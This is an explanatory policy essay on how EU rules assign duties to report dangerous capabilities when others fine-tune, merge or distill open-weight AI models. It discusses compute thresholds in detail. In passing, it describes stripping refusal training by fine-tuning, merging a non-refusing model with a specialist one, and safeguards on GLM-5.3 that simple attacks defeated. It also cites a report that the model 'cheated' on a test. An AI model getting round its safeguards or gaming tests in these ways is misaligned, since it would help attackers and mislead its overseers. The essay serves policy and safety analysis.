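# Who must report dangerous capabilities found in open-weight and fine-tuned AI models

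## What happens to responsibility when model weights are released

An open-weight AI model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. OpenAI, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Amazon and others have published such models, and both individuals and large companies build on them. Some of these models have, or may acquire, dangerous capabilities, meaning abilities that could materially help someone cause mass harm, such as by assisting with a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without human guidance. The European Union and several US states now require AI developers to report certain incidents to a public authority. Those duties fall mainly on the company that trained the model. If someone else alters a downloaded copy, and the altered copy has a dangerous capability the original lacked, it is much less clear who should report this to the authority, or who would know about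 it.

### Weights and what a release permits

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, arranged in a fixed structure called the architecture. The weights are close to random at the start of training. The training program feeds the model text, measures how badly the model predicted each next fragment, and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. After trillions of fragments, the weights store whatever the model has learned to do. Someone who has the file of weights and knows the architecture can run the model on their own hardware without contacting the developer again.

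The developer of a closed model keeps the weights to itself. Customers send requests over the internet, so every use passes through the developer's servers. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) that the developer can therefore detect misuse, ban users, repair safeguards as weaknesses emerge, and withdraw the model. A developer that publishes the weights permanently loses these controls. But users can then keep their data on their own machines, adapt the model to a particular task, and rely on a version that no provider can change or retire. Some safety research, including some of AISI's own, also needs access to weights.

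Open-weight models have safeguards, mostly training to decline harmful requests. But that training is stored in the weights, which the user now holds, and AISI notes that it is often easy to reverse. AISI's US government counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, resisted trick prompts better than other Chinese open-weight models CAISI had tested. CAISI (2026) added that users who host such a model themselves can get round its safeguards however robust they are.

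### How an unreported ability can appear

A developer can test its model thoroughly, report its findings honestly, and still be wrong about what the model will do after others modify it. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) distinguishes two ways a later developer can raise the risk, by improving the model's capabilities or by weakening its safety features. Either can happen by accident. For example, a firm that makes a model better at finding bugs in the firm's own software also makes it better at finding bugs in other people's software.

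The most common technique is fine-tuning, which means further training of an existing model on new data. It adjusts the model's numbers in the same way as the original training, but usually needs far less compute because it starts from an already trained model. A few thousand worked examples may be enough to teach a new format, a specialism, or a habit of never refusing. Further training can also take a base model well beyond its abilities at release. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes Z.ai's announcement that GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that "every gain comes from post-training", the stage of training that follows the initial pass over a huge body of text. Those gains included a marked rise in hacking ability. Z.ai had resources that a small team lacks, so the example does not show that anyone could have achieved this cheaply.

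Merging combines the weights of two or more models with the same architecture into one model. The simplest method averages the corresponding weights. Merging needs very little computation and no new data. Suppose one hobbyist publishes a version of a model with deeper knowledge of chemistry, and another publishes a version that no longer refuses requests. A third person can merge them and may get a model with both properties, which neither hobbyist built or tested.

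Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher, so that it acquires similar abilities. The student can have a different architecture and owner. Its maker needs only the teacher's answers, so even closed models can be distilled. Accusations of distilling closed models are common and hard to prove. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested GLM-5.2 might be an illegal distillation of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.8. Z.ai, which developed GLM-5.2, did not respond to a request for comment. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports a similar allegation by the US science adviser Michael Kratsios against the Chinese company Moonshot AI. If the teacher is an open-weight model, the student's maker can generate as many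 answers as it likes without a provider noticing.

A model can also show new abilities when its weights haven't changed. Developers surround models with scaffolding, which is software that lets a model run programs, search the web, keep notes and try again after a failure. In late 2026 two OpenAI models took control of a hardened simulated company network in every completed run of an AISI test. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports AISI's caution that better scaffolding, a bigger budget or a human steering the agent could each have improved the result. These were closed models, but the same caution applies to any model. When AISI tested open-weight models in July, it made no special effort to get their best performance and thought its scores were probably a slight underestimate.

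Someone who gives a model better tools has arguably not modified the model at all. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a model consists of its trained parameters and architecture, while a system is the model plus other components, such as the interface that handles inputs and outputs. A Chinese court had to draw this distinction in a case over the application AlienChat, which the paper discusses. The court convicted the application's developers of producing obscene material and found that the fault lay in the system they had built, because its components had elicited the behaviour from the underlying model. A reporting duty triggered only by changes to a model would miss capabilities that come from the tools around it.

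### Measuring training

Several of the rules on reporting depend on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation: one addition or multiplication. A standard estimate is

C = 6 × N × D

where C is the compute, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens, the fragments of text (often a short word or part of a longer one) that the model processes. The 6 has a simple origin. Running one token through the model takes roughly one multiplication and one addition for each parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as much again.

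Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10^11 × 10^13, or 6 × 10^24 FLOP. Fine-tuning it on 100 million tokens, about as much text as several hundred books, takes 6 × 10^11 × 10^8, or 6 × 10^19 FLOP, which is one hundred-thousandth of the original compute. The European Commission's guidelines begin to treat a modifier as a provider with its own duties when the modification uses a third of the original compute, which for this model would require more than 3 trillion tokens.

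These magnitudes are realistic. Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a public database of models, estimates 4.9 × 10^24 FLOP for OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b and 5.8 × 10^24 for Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Both are below the EU AI Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. According to the European Commission, the Act presumes that models above this threshold belong to its most capable and most heavily regulated class. Many recent models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and for these models N counts only that fraction. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, for example, has 235 billion parameters but uses 22 billion at a time. Epoch AI estimates 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP for it, but counting every parameter would increase that figure more than tenfold and put the model above the EU threshold.

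### Who stands along the chain

Six kinds of actor can be involved between a model's first training run and any eventual harm. The original developer trains the model and publishes it. A downstream modifier alters it and may publish the result for others to alter again. Hosting platforms such as Hugging Face store the files and distribute copies, while companies such as Together and Fireworks run open-weight models on their own servers for paying customers. Users apply the model to tasks. Outside evaluators, who may be private firms, academics or rival developers, test it. A public authority may receive reports, run its own tests, or both.

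GLM-5.3 illustrates much of this chain. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai warned in August 2026 that the model was very good at finding and exploiting security flaws, and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls. After that delay, Z.ai could no longer decide who had the model, and the findings came from other people. On 17 September, CAISI published an assessment that ranked GLM-5.3 first among open-weight models in cyber ability. Twelve days later, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026) that the model could build complete cyber exploits on its own, and that simple techniques defeated its safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated attempts.

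Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which sells competing closed models and so has an interest in the comparison. However, Irregular, a private evaluator, reached a compatible result with the officially released weights. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that the model refused none of Irregular's 13 offensive scenarios and completed three at least once, Irregular's strongest result for any open-weight model. In a separate test, the model had to find flaws planted in open-source code. Irregular cautioned that this score may overstate the model's ability to discover new flaws, because remembered code had contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs it examined.

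Knowledge of the model and control over it are split among the parties in this chain. Z.ai knew how it had trained GLM-5.3 but could not track the copies. A modifier knows what it changed but, as Williams and colleagues point out, may know too little about the underlying model to judge the risk, while the original developer cannot foresee every change that others will make. An organisation that runs the model on its own machines may be the only party that sees what its copy does. It also takes over access control, logging, monitoring and testing, which eWeek's *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* describes as a shift of responsibility to the user.

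### Why a report counts for more when no one can recall the model

When someone discovers a dangerous capability in a closed model, the developer can add a filter the same day or switch the model off. Reporting it to the authorities is useful, but is only one of several remedies. Once the weights are released, most of the other remedies are gone, leaving mainly the option of warning people who might be attacked and those deciding whether to publish the next model.

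Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 finding that GLM-5.3 could take security fixes for the Firefox browser that were public but had not yet reached users and turn them into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each. No report could remove that ability from the copies in circulation, but a browser maker that hears of it can shorten the time between publishing a fix and shipping it. The weights may also help defenders. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in 2026, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

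How much time a warning gives depends partly on how far open-weight models trail closed ones. In May 2026, Epoch AI put the average lag since January at four months on its general capability index, about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. On cyber tasks, AISI found in July that leading open-weight models performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. It warned against applying this finding to other abilities. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published by Epoch AI, reported a lag of six to seven months for GLM-5.3, but it used a different measure from AISI's, so the figure is not evidence that the gap has widened again. On a general index, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) calculated that on 3 December the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93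 days behind the closed frontier, and the best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

The true lag may be longer. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compares public benchmarks with private ones and suggests the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Raschka also notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private. Even so, an authority that learns of a dangerous ability in a closed model should probably plan for something similar to be free to download within months.

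### Five cases and four answers

A legal obstacle comes before any question of who should report. Most incident-reporting laws apply only once harm has occurred or an event on a statutory list has taken place, so a capability that someone merely demonstrates in a test may not be reportable by anyone. With that in mind, five situations serve as test cases for the rules:

1. Outsiders find a dangerous capability in the unaltered weights of a released model.
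2. A small team brings the capability out by cheap fine-tuning.
3. A company retrains an open-weight model with more than a third of the compute that went into the original.
4. The capability appears after a chain of small changes by different people, or in a distilled model.
5. The original developer is foreign, or used too little compute for the US state laws to cover it.

Lawmakers can place the duty to report on whoever modifies the model, at least when the change is large, because the modifier chose the change and knows what went into it. They can leave it with the original developer, who made the model available and usually has the most expertise. They can limit it to the few companies that train the largest models, which spares small firms and hobbyists. Or they can place it on whoever finds the capability, since that person may be the only one who knows about it.

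## The modifier reports if the change is large enough: the EU's one-third rule

A team that fine-tunes a model knows what it changed, sees the results first and holds the only copy until it publishes. The original developer may never learn that the altered version exists. Hacker and Holweg rely partly on this point in *The regulation of fine-tuning* when they argue that the AI Act should cover modifiers. They imagine an organisation that takes one of the most capable models and trains it further on hate speech from the forum 4chan. If only original developers had safety duties, nobody would have to test the result, because the organisation would have no duties and the original developer would have none for a version it took no part in fine-tuning.

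No one can recall the original weights, but the modifier can still withhold the altered copy until publishing it. A modifier who expects to be held responsible for the release has a reason to test the copy first. Hacker and Holweg point out that anyone who keeps the base version can run the same tests on both versions and see whether a harmful behaviour came from the original or from the change. With an open-weight model, the modifier can download the base version.

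Many people modify open-weight models, mostly without dangerous effects, and a hobbyist cannot do the testing that regulators expect of a large laboratory. The EU therefore places obligations on modifiers only when the change is large, which it judges mainly by training compute.

### Becoming a provider

The AI Act's rules on AI systems apply to several kinds of actor, including importers, distributors and deployers (roughly, professional users). Its rules on general-purpose models, meaning models that can competently do a wide range of tasks, bind only the provider, as the European Commission explains in its AI Act Service Desk FAQ. A modifier therefore has no duties under the general-purpose model rules unless it counts as a provider.

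Article 3(3) of the Act defines a provider as anyone who develops a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under their own name or trademark, whether or not they charge. Placing a model on the market means supplying it for distribution or use in the EU for the first time, as part of a commercial activity. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give examples in paragraphs 51 to 53. Uploading a model to a public repository can count, as can offering it through an online interface or building it into a phone app. The provider is the company that uploads the model, not the platform that hosts the repository. It does not matter where the provider is based.

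The one-third rule applies only to companies other than the model's original provider. Under paragraph 23, everything the same provider does to a model after its large initial training run counts as part of the same model. GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 share a base model, so on this approach they are one model, however much compute Z.ai used between them. A different company that used the same compute to modify the same weights might have become the provider of a new model. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final guidelines, lists this restriction among the points that the Commission made explicit in the final text.

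### A third of the original compute

The Act does not specify when a modifier becomes a provider. Its recitals, the explanatory passages at the front, say that people may fine-tune models "into new models" and that a modifier's duties should cover only the modification. The Commission set the threshold in its guidelines.

The 2025 text of these guidelines appears to be current, although law firms have given it conflicting dates. CMS's *General-purpose AI models* gives 18 July 2025, the date on the official document. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) gives 18 July 2026 in one place and 28 April 2026 in another, but the rules it describes match the 2025 text. The Commission's publication page showed no amendment in May 2026, and Mayer Brown's summary of the Digital Omnibus, the package of amendments to the AI Act that took effect on 27 July 2026, lists no change for modifiers. Some cross-references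 in the 2025 text are wrong. Paragraph 32, for example, points to paragraph 60 for a threshold that is in paragraph 63.

Under paragraph 62, a modification makes someone a provider only when it significantly alters how general the model is, what it can do or how much systemic risk it poses. Since that is hard to measure, paragraph 63 adds an indicative criterion, which is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the modifier cannot be expected to know that compute figure and cannot estimate it, paragraph 64 replaces the relative threshold with a fixed one. The fixed threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP (about 3.3 × 10^24) if the original is a model with systemic risk, the Act's class of most capable models, and a third of 10^23 FLOP (about 3.3 × 10^22) if it is any other general-purpose model. The Commission uses 10^23 FLOP as a rough dividing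 line between general-purpose models and smaller ones.

The Commission expects a modification this large to change a model enough to justify each of a provider's duties. Authorities, and companies that build on the model, may need to know how its properties have changed. That much extra training probably used a lot of new data, which justifies the duties on copyright and on disclosing training content. If the original was a model with systemic risk, the Commission considers that its provider could not reasonably have foreseen how such a modification would change that risk.

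Paragraph 66 explains why the threshold is a fraction and not a fixed number. Further training on a given amount of text costs more compute for a large model than for a small one, because the cost rises with the number of parameters. A fixed threshold would therefore treat people who modify large models more harshly than people who make the same change to small ones. The formula for training compute, 6 × N × D, shows how the fraction removes the difference. If the modifier trains all N parameters, the condition is

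6 × N × D_new > (6 × N × D_original) / 3

and N cancels, leaving D_new > D_original / 3. The modifier must train on more than a third as many tokens as the original developer did.

This makes the rule neutral between large and small models, as the Commission intended, but not between models trained on more and less text. Suppose two models have the same number of parameters, but one developer used 3 trillion training tokens and the other used 15 trillion. Someone who trains both models on the same 2 trillion new tokens becomes a provider of the first but not the second. The Commission offers no evidence on whether the second model really changes less. It calls compute an imperfect proxy for capabilities and says it may revise the approach.

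In paragraph 67, the Commission also acknowledges that few modifications may currently meet the criterion. It calls the criterion "primarily forward-looking" and expects more modifiers to become providers as they use more compute.

### What a modifier above the threshold owes

A modifier that crosses the threshold when changing a model with systemic risk becomes the provider of a new model with systemic risk. Under paragraph 70, the new version is presumed to have high-impact capabilities too, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Article 52 requires the modifier to notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will be met. Companies plan large training runs in advance, so the deadline can fall before training has finished.

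This notice reaches a public authority before any harm has occurred, but the Commission mainly wants it to state the amount of compute, to two significant figures, and how the modifier estimated it. The modifier has to discuss what the model can do only if it contests the classification, so the law still lacks a general duty to report dangerous capabilities. To contest the classification, the modifier has to show that the model is less capable than the most advanced models or, exceptionally, that it poses no systemic risk for some other reason, and having good safeguards is not enough.

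Contesting a model's classification may become easier as the model ages. The Commission reads "most advanced" as a moving standard, so someone who retrains a leading 2024 model could argue that it no longer ranks near the top. Hacker and Holweg object to this reading because a model could leave the regulated class while remaining just as dangerous.

Unless the Commission accepts such an argument, the modifier has all the duties of Article 55. It must evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, assess and reduce systemic risks, and protect the model against theft. It must also report serious incidents without undue delay to the AI Office, which enforces these rules for the Commission, and where appropriate to national authorities. A serious incident is either a serious cybersecurity breach involving the model or its infrastructure, or an incident or malfunction of the model that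 directly or indirectly leads to a harm listed in Article 3(49), such as a death or serious damage to property. Providers file these reports through the secure platform EU SEND, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers that breach their duties up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

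Most open-weight models with published compute estimates were trained with less than 10^25 FLOP, and modifiers of those models have far fewer duties. Once they become providers, they must document the modification, inform companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the new training data. If they are outside the EU, they must also appoint a representative there. A modifier who publishes the result free of charge under an open-source licence, with its weights, architecture and instructions for use, only has to adopt the copyright policy and publish the data summary.

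None of this includes incident reporting. A company might retrain a mid-sized open-weight model with half of the original compute and then find that the new version can break into corporate networks. These rules would require it to tell the public what data it used, but not to tell any authority about the break-ins it simulated. That changes if the total compute passes 10^25 FLOP or the Commission designates the model as having systemic risk. The Commission can do so on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, but either way someone must first notice the capability.

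### The numbers for Llama 3.1 405B

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B is one of the few open-weight models well above 10^25 FLOP. It has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so the standard formula (6 × parameters × tokens) gives about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. One third of that is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, which corresponds to 5.2 trillion tokens of further training.

Fine-tuning the same model on 100 million tokens takes about 2.4 × 10^20 FLOP, about 1/50,000 of the threshold. A company could use 10^25 FLOP to modify Llama and still be below the threshold, though that is about twice Epoch AI's estimate for the entire training of gpt-oss-120b.

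The table compares Llama with two models whose compute Epoch AI has estimated. The last column applies only when the modifier can neither know nor estimate the original model's compute.

| Original model | Training compute (FLOP) | One third | Fallback threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 1.3 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 1.9 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^22 |
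| gpt-oss-120b | 4.9 × 10^24 | 1.6 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^22 |

Under the fallbacks, oddly, whether the same change to the same model makes a company a provider can depend on whether the company knows the original model's training compute. If a company uses 5 × 10^24 FLOP to modify Llama and knows Meta's figure, or can work it out, it has used about 13% of the original compute and is not a provider. If it can do neither, the threshold drops to 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, and the company becomes the provider of a model with systemic risk and must meet all of Article 55's requirements. For gpt-oss-120b, the threshold is about fifty times lower when the modifier doesn't know the original compute and can't work it out.

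This is because each fallback is a third of the minimum compute for its class. Almost any model in the class used more than the minimum, so a third of its actual compute is higher than the fallback. The exception is a model that the Commission has designated even though it used less than 10^25 FLOP. If such a model took 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train, a third of that is 1.7 × 10^24, and a modifier who does not know the figure would use a threshold twice as high.

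This should rarely matter for well-known open-weight models. Anyone with the files can count the parameters, many developers publish the number of training tokens, and the Commission accepts estimates with a 30% margin of error. The problem arises when a developer keeps its token count secret, although a modifier might still find an outside estimate. The Commission does not say whether a modifier must look for one.

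Under Article 111, providers of models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024, which gives it until then. Anyone who modifies that model enough to cross the threshold today is placing a new model on the market, so their duties would seem to start immediately, before Meta's.

### Points the guidelines leave open

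The largest uncertainty is whether compute alone determines if a modifier becomes a provider, or is only evidence of a significant change. The guidelines and the Service Desk FAQ call the one-third figure "an indicative criterion" for such a change. A second FAQ, which the European Commission published alongside the guidelines, says modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically when" they use more than a third of the original compute. A small team could fine-tune a model with very little compute and end up with one that gives competent help with a biological weapon. The team would not be a provider under the second FAQ's wording, but it could be under paragraph 62, because the model's capabilities and systemic risk have both changed significantly.

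The guidelines support both readings. Paragraph 9 always requires a case-by-case assessment, which fits badly with a threshold that settles the matter alone. However, under paragraph 20 a model below 10^23 FLOP can still qualify as general-purpose if it is general enough, and the guidelines include no such exception for modifiers. The threshold is probably best read as indicative, since the guidelines are the more considered document. But neither text is binding, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can give an authoritative answer. Until it does, the Commission, as the sole enforcer of these rules, would have trouble fining a small team that had relied on the Commission's own FAQ.

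The guidelines refer to the compute used for "the modification" and do not explain how to count several. If a company trains a model with a fifth of the original compute in spring and another fifth in autumn, each modification is below the one-third threshold, but together they exceed it. Counting them together would match the way the Commission treats original providers, whose successive versions count as one model. It would also stop modifiers from avoiding the threshold by releasing in instalments.

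Sometimes it is unclear who the modifier is. Many developers let customers fine-tune a model through an API, where the customer sends the training data and the weights stay on the developer's servers. According to a footnote to paragraph 60, control over the weights may be important in deciding whether the original provider or the customer made the change. For a closed model, this suggests that the developer did. The result would then be part of its existing model, and the one-third threshold would not apply. Open-weight models can involve a third party. When a hosting company such as Together or Fireworks fine-tunes a downloaded model for a customer, the host controls the weights, the customer chose the data, and the original developer knows nothing about it. The Act's definition of a provider includes anyone who has a model developed and markets it under their own name, which suggests that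 the customer is the provider. According to the Service Desk FAQ, contracts between the parties can also matter.

Some modifiers are outside the rules however much they change a model. The Commission says that an open-source release "can" count as placing a model on the market, but this requires a commercial activity. A university group or hobbyist who uploads an altered model non-commercially may therefore never become a provider, and the Act exempts models developed and used solely for scientific research. An organisation that modifies a model but never releases it may also not become a provider, unless it needs the model to provide a product or service to others or the model affects people's rights in the EU. Outside those exceptions, a company that finds a dangerous capability in an altered model it never released has no duty under these rules to report it. A criminal group that retrains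 a model for its own attacks also places nothing on the market, though it would not report even if it had to.

Under paragraph 59, an original developer can also avoid being the model's provider in the EU by clearly and unequivocally excluding the EU market. Whoever builds the model into a system and offers that system in the EU then becomes the model's provider, even if they changed none of the weights. This burden is much heavier than a modifier's because it isn't limited to a change that the company made and understands. The Commission does not explain how the exclusion works for weights that anyone in the EU can in practice download, or who is responsible when an outsider makes a small modification to an excluded model and uploads only the weights.

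Finally, a modification can push a smaller model over the 10^25 line. According to Hacker and Holweg, under the consultation draft of April 2025 a modifier would also have become a provider if the original compute and its own together crossed 10^25 FLOP for the first time. The final section on modifiers omits that alternative. Yet under paragraph 121, in the annex on measuring compute, a model's total still includes the compute used to train any weights it inherits. If the original model was trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and a modifier adds 2 × 10^24, the total is 1.1 × 10^25, enough for the Act to presume systemic risk. But the modifier used only 22% of the original compute, so it is not a provider on the one-third criterion. The original developer's own model is still below the line, so no one has the Article 55 duties.

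This gap is narrow for ordinary fine-tuning. If B is the original compute, a modification of up to a third brings the total to at most 4B/3, which exceeds 10^25 only when B is above 7.5 × 10^24. Kimi K2.5 and gpt-oss-120b are both below that, so any modification that brought either model over 10^25 would also exceed the one-third threshold. Merging is harder to fit into the one-third rule. Combining two separately trained models of 6 × 10^24 FLOP each gives a total of 1.2 × 10^25 under paragraph 121, although the merging itself uses almost no compute. A court could close the gap by holding that crossing 10^25 is itself a significant change in systemic risk, which is all that paragraph 62 requires.

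### Judging a modification by its consequences

Hacker and Holweg, writing about the consultation draft, accept the one-third threshold but would not rely on it alone. They first consider two simpler approaches. One would treat every fine-tuned model as substantially modified unless tests show that its risks have not materially changed. That fits the Act's focus on risk, but many small firms could not carry out the tests. The other, the Commission's, is clear and easy to apply but misses small changes with large effects. Hacker and Holweg cite research on emergent misalignment, in which a little fine-tuning changes a model's behaviour widely and unexpectedly. They conclude that no purely formal measure, whether compute or dataset size, can separate harmless modifications from dangerous ones.

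Their own proposal, the compute and consequence scanning test, keeps the threshold and adds a short risk scan for modifiers below it. The scan draws on failure mode and effects analysis, which engineers use to list the ways a product can fail and rank them by severity, likelihood and ease of detection. A modifier becomes a provider if it crosses the compute threshold or if the scan shows a major new risk, unless there is extensive evidence to the contrary. Fine-tuning on well-curated industrial data would normally pass the scan, but fine-tuning on hate speech would not, even if it used very little compute.

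The scan can also cover changes that involve no training, such as retrieval-augmented generation, in which software looks up documents and passes them to the model along with the user's question. A company that connected a model to the files of a nuclear oversight agency might become a provider, while one that connected it to its own ordinary archive would not. Hacker and Holweg would apply their test only to catastrophic risks and leave other risks to liability law and the Act's rules on high-risk systems. The test would still cover some of the abilities that come from the tools around a model, which a compute threshold misses.

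They would also match the duties to the risk. A modifier whose change affects ordinary risks, such as discrimination or false statements about people, would have the basic duties of documentation and copyright. Article 55, which includes incident reporting, would apply only if the change affected systemic risk. The small team with the biological-weapons model would then be a provider with full safety duties.

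The legal basis is less certain than the policy argument. Article 25 of the Act makes someone who substantially modifies a high-risk AI system its provider, but it does not mention general-purpose models. Hacker and Holweg apply the article to these models by analogy, with support from the recital on fine-tuning, but admit that a court could read the Act the other way. The Commission opened the draft threshold for comment in spring 2025, then kept it at one third and did not add a scan.

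The scan also has a practical weakness because the modifier performs it. A careless or malicious modifier will find nothing, and an honest one will look for risks that its data suggest, such as bias in a biased dataset. Emergent misalignment is unexpected, so the evidence that undermines the compute threshold also counts against a scan that does not test the model. A scan is more promising when the modifier is trying to make a model better at chemistry or at finding software flaws, because the danger is then closely related to the purpose. Even then, passing the duties of Article 55 to the modifier would not by itself produce a report of the capability. The modifier would have to assess and reduce the risk, but it would have to file an incident report only after a serious incident.

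## The original developer stays responsible for smaller changes

A small team that fine-tunes a model with little compute stays below the one-third threshold and has no duties as a provider. The obvious alternative is to hold the original developer responsible. On this view, whoever releases weights is responsible for what others can foreseeably turn them into. The original developer usually knows most about testing the model and can predict some of what other people will do with it. For example, a developer that relies on training its model to refuse harmful requests should expect someone to train the refusals away.

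That responsibility could apply before or after release. Before release, a developer might have to test what capabilities modest fine-tuning brings out, and withhold the weights if the result is too dangerous. After release, it might have to tell an authority when it learns that someone else's modified copy is dangerous. Lawmakers have been more willing to require testing than reporting.

### The gap below the threshold

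Neither the AI Act nor the Commission's guidelines specify who must comply when a modification is too small to make the modifier a provider. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out that this gap could defeat the Act's transparency rules. Fine-tuning on new data can give a model different biases and risks, yet nobody would have to update its documentation. Orrick infers that the original provider stays responsible, even if it had no part in the change, but calls this only an "implicit suggestion" of the rules.

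Orrick makes an exception for a modified model that the licensee markets under its own name or trademark. It bases this on the Blue Guide, the Commission's handbook on EU product law. The exception could cover most published fine-tuned versions of open-weight models, because people usually upload them to their own accounts under new names. The exception also conflicts with paragraph 62 of the guidelines, under which a modifier becomes a provider only if the change is significant. The Blue Guide passage that the Commission quotes in paragraph 61 concerns important changes to a product, not the name on it.

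Even if Orrick is right, its reading would have little effect on incident reporting. Developers of models trained with less than 10^25 FLOP, such as gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5, normally have no duty to report incidents even for their own releases, and Orrick's reading would not create one for copies that others fine-tune.

### Does the text support Orrick's reading?

The best argument for Orrick's reading is that a provider's safety duties last for the model's whole lifecycle. Providers of models with systemic risk must continuously assess and reduce the risks, and the European Commission says the lifecycle covers development, market availability and use. People keep using open weights long after release, often in altered form. The Act's definition of systemic risk also includes reasonably foreseeable harm that can spread along the value chain, the series of companies that build on a model.

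The Commission shifts duties above the threshold because the original provider cannot foresee the effects of such large modifications. This offers some further support for keeping the provider responsible below the threshold, since it suggests that the provider can foresee the effects of smaller changes and should allow for them. But the inference is weak, because small changes can also have effects that nobody expected, as research on emergent misalignment shows. The Commission is also discussing what a provider can anticipate in its risk assessment, which does not settle whether the provider must later report on copies that other people make.

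The main argument against Orrick's reading is that paragraph 23 counts later development as part of the lifecycle only if it is "performed by the provider or on behalf of the provider". When another actor modifies the model, "different considerations apply", and the Commission refers readers to its section on modifiers, which does not make the original developer responsible for modifications below the threshold. Orrick itself notes that the Act does not require modifiers to tell the original provider what they have changed. Under Orrick's reading, the provider would therefore have to document changes it might not know about.

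The text best supports a compromise in which the original provider must consider foreseeable modifications when it assesses its own model, but does not take on a provider's duties for every altered copy. It might still have to report harm done with a lightly altered copy, because a serious incident can involve indirect harm and a court could decide that the released weights had indirectly led to that harm. This argument does not apply if the altered copy has not yet harmed anyone.

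### What the Code of Practice adds

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* gives a fuller account of what a provider should do before and after release. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues led the groups that drafted this voluntary code, whose safety chapter is relevant only to models with systemic risk. Under Measure 5.1, signatories need safeguards that suit their release strategy and withstand deliberate attacks, such as fine-tuning attacks. Under Measure 4.1, they must also leave a safety margin in case capabilities later improve or people get round the safeguards. A developer would therefore struggle to justify an open release if its only safeguard was refusal training that outsiders could easily reverse.

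After release, signatories must monitor what the model can do as well as how people use it. Measure 3.5 lists possible methods, including anonymous reporting channels, rewards for finding flaws, and watching software repositories, known malware and public forums. A developer can use all of these without seeing what happens on users' machines, although it may not learn much from them.

Signatories must normally also give enough independent evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. Publishing the weights can provide this access, but if the developer also has an internal version that never refuses, evaluators may need that too. Signatories may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules on responsible testing. They also may not delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days, unless there are exceptional circumstances, such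 as when disclosure would materially increase the risk.

Measure 9.1 requires signatories to look for serious incidents in outside sources such as police and media reports, research papers, social media and incident databases. They must also tell modifiers, users and other third parties about any direct channels for reporting incidents to the developer or the authorities. This makes reporting easier for modifiers, but the measure does not require them to report.

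Under Measure 9.3, a signatory that knows or reasonably suspects that its model led to a serious incident must send an initial report to the AI Office. It has two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, property or the environment. The period starts when the signatory becomes aware of its model's involvement, so it may never start if a criminal uses a renamed copy and nobody identifies the original.

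The Code comes closest to requiring a report of a dangerous capability in Measure 7.6, on updating the Model Report. Signatories give the AI Office this report by the time they place a model on the market, and must explain in it why they consider the model's systemic risks acceptable. Even if no one has been harmed, they must update it when they have reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined that explanation. Examples include near misses, a material change in capabilities through further training or new tools, and signs that the risk assessment was materially inaccurate. They must normally give the AI Office the new version within five business days of approving it internally.

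Suppose that academics spend a few hundred dollars fine-tuning a released model and find that it now gives competent help with a biological weapon. The altered copy may not legally count as the original developer's model, but the experiment is still evidence about the original because it shows how easily others can bring out the capability. If the developer had told the AI Office that its safeguards would withstand such fine-tuning, it would have to correct its report. If it had assumed that users would remove the safeguards and had judged the risk acceptable, it would have to update the report only if the result was more dangerous than it expected. The Code allows a "reasonable amount of time" to complete the update, which is much looser than the deadlines for incidents.

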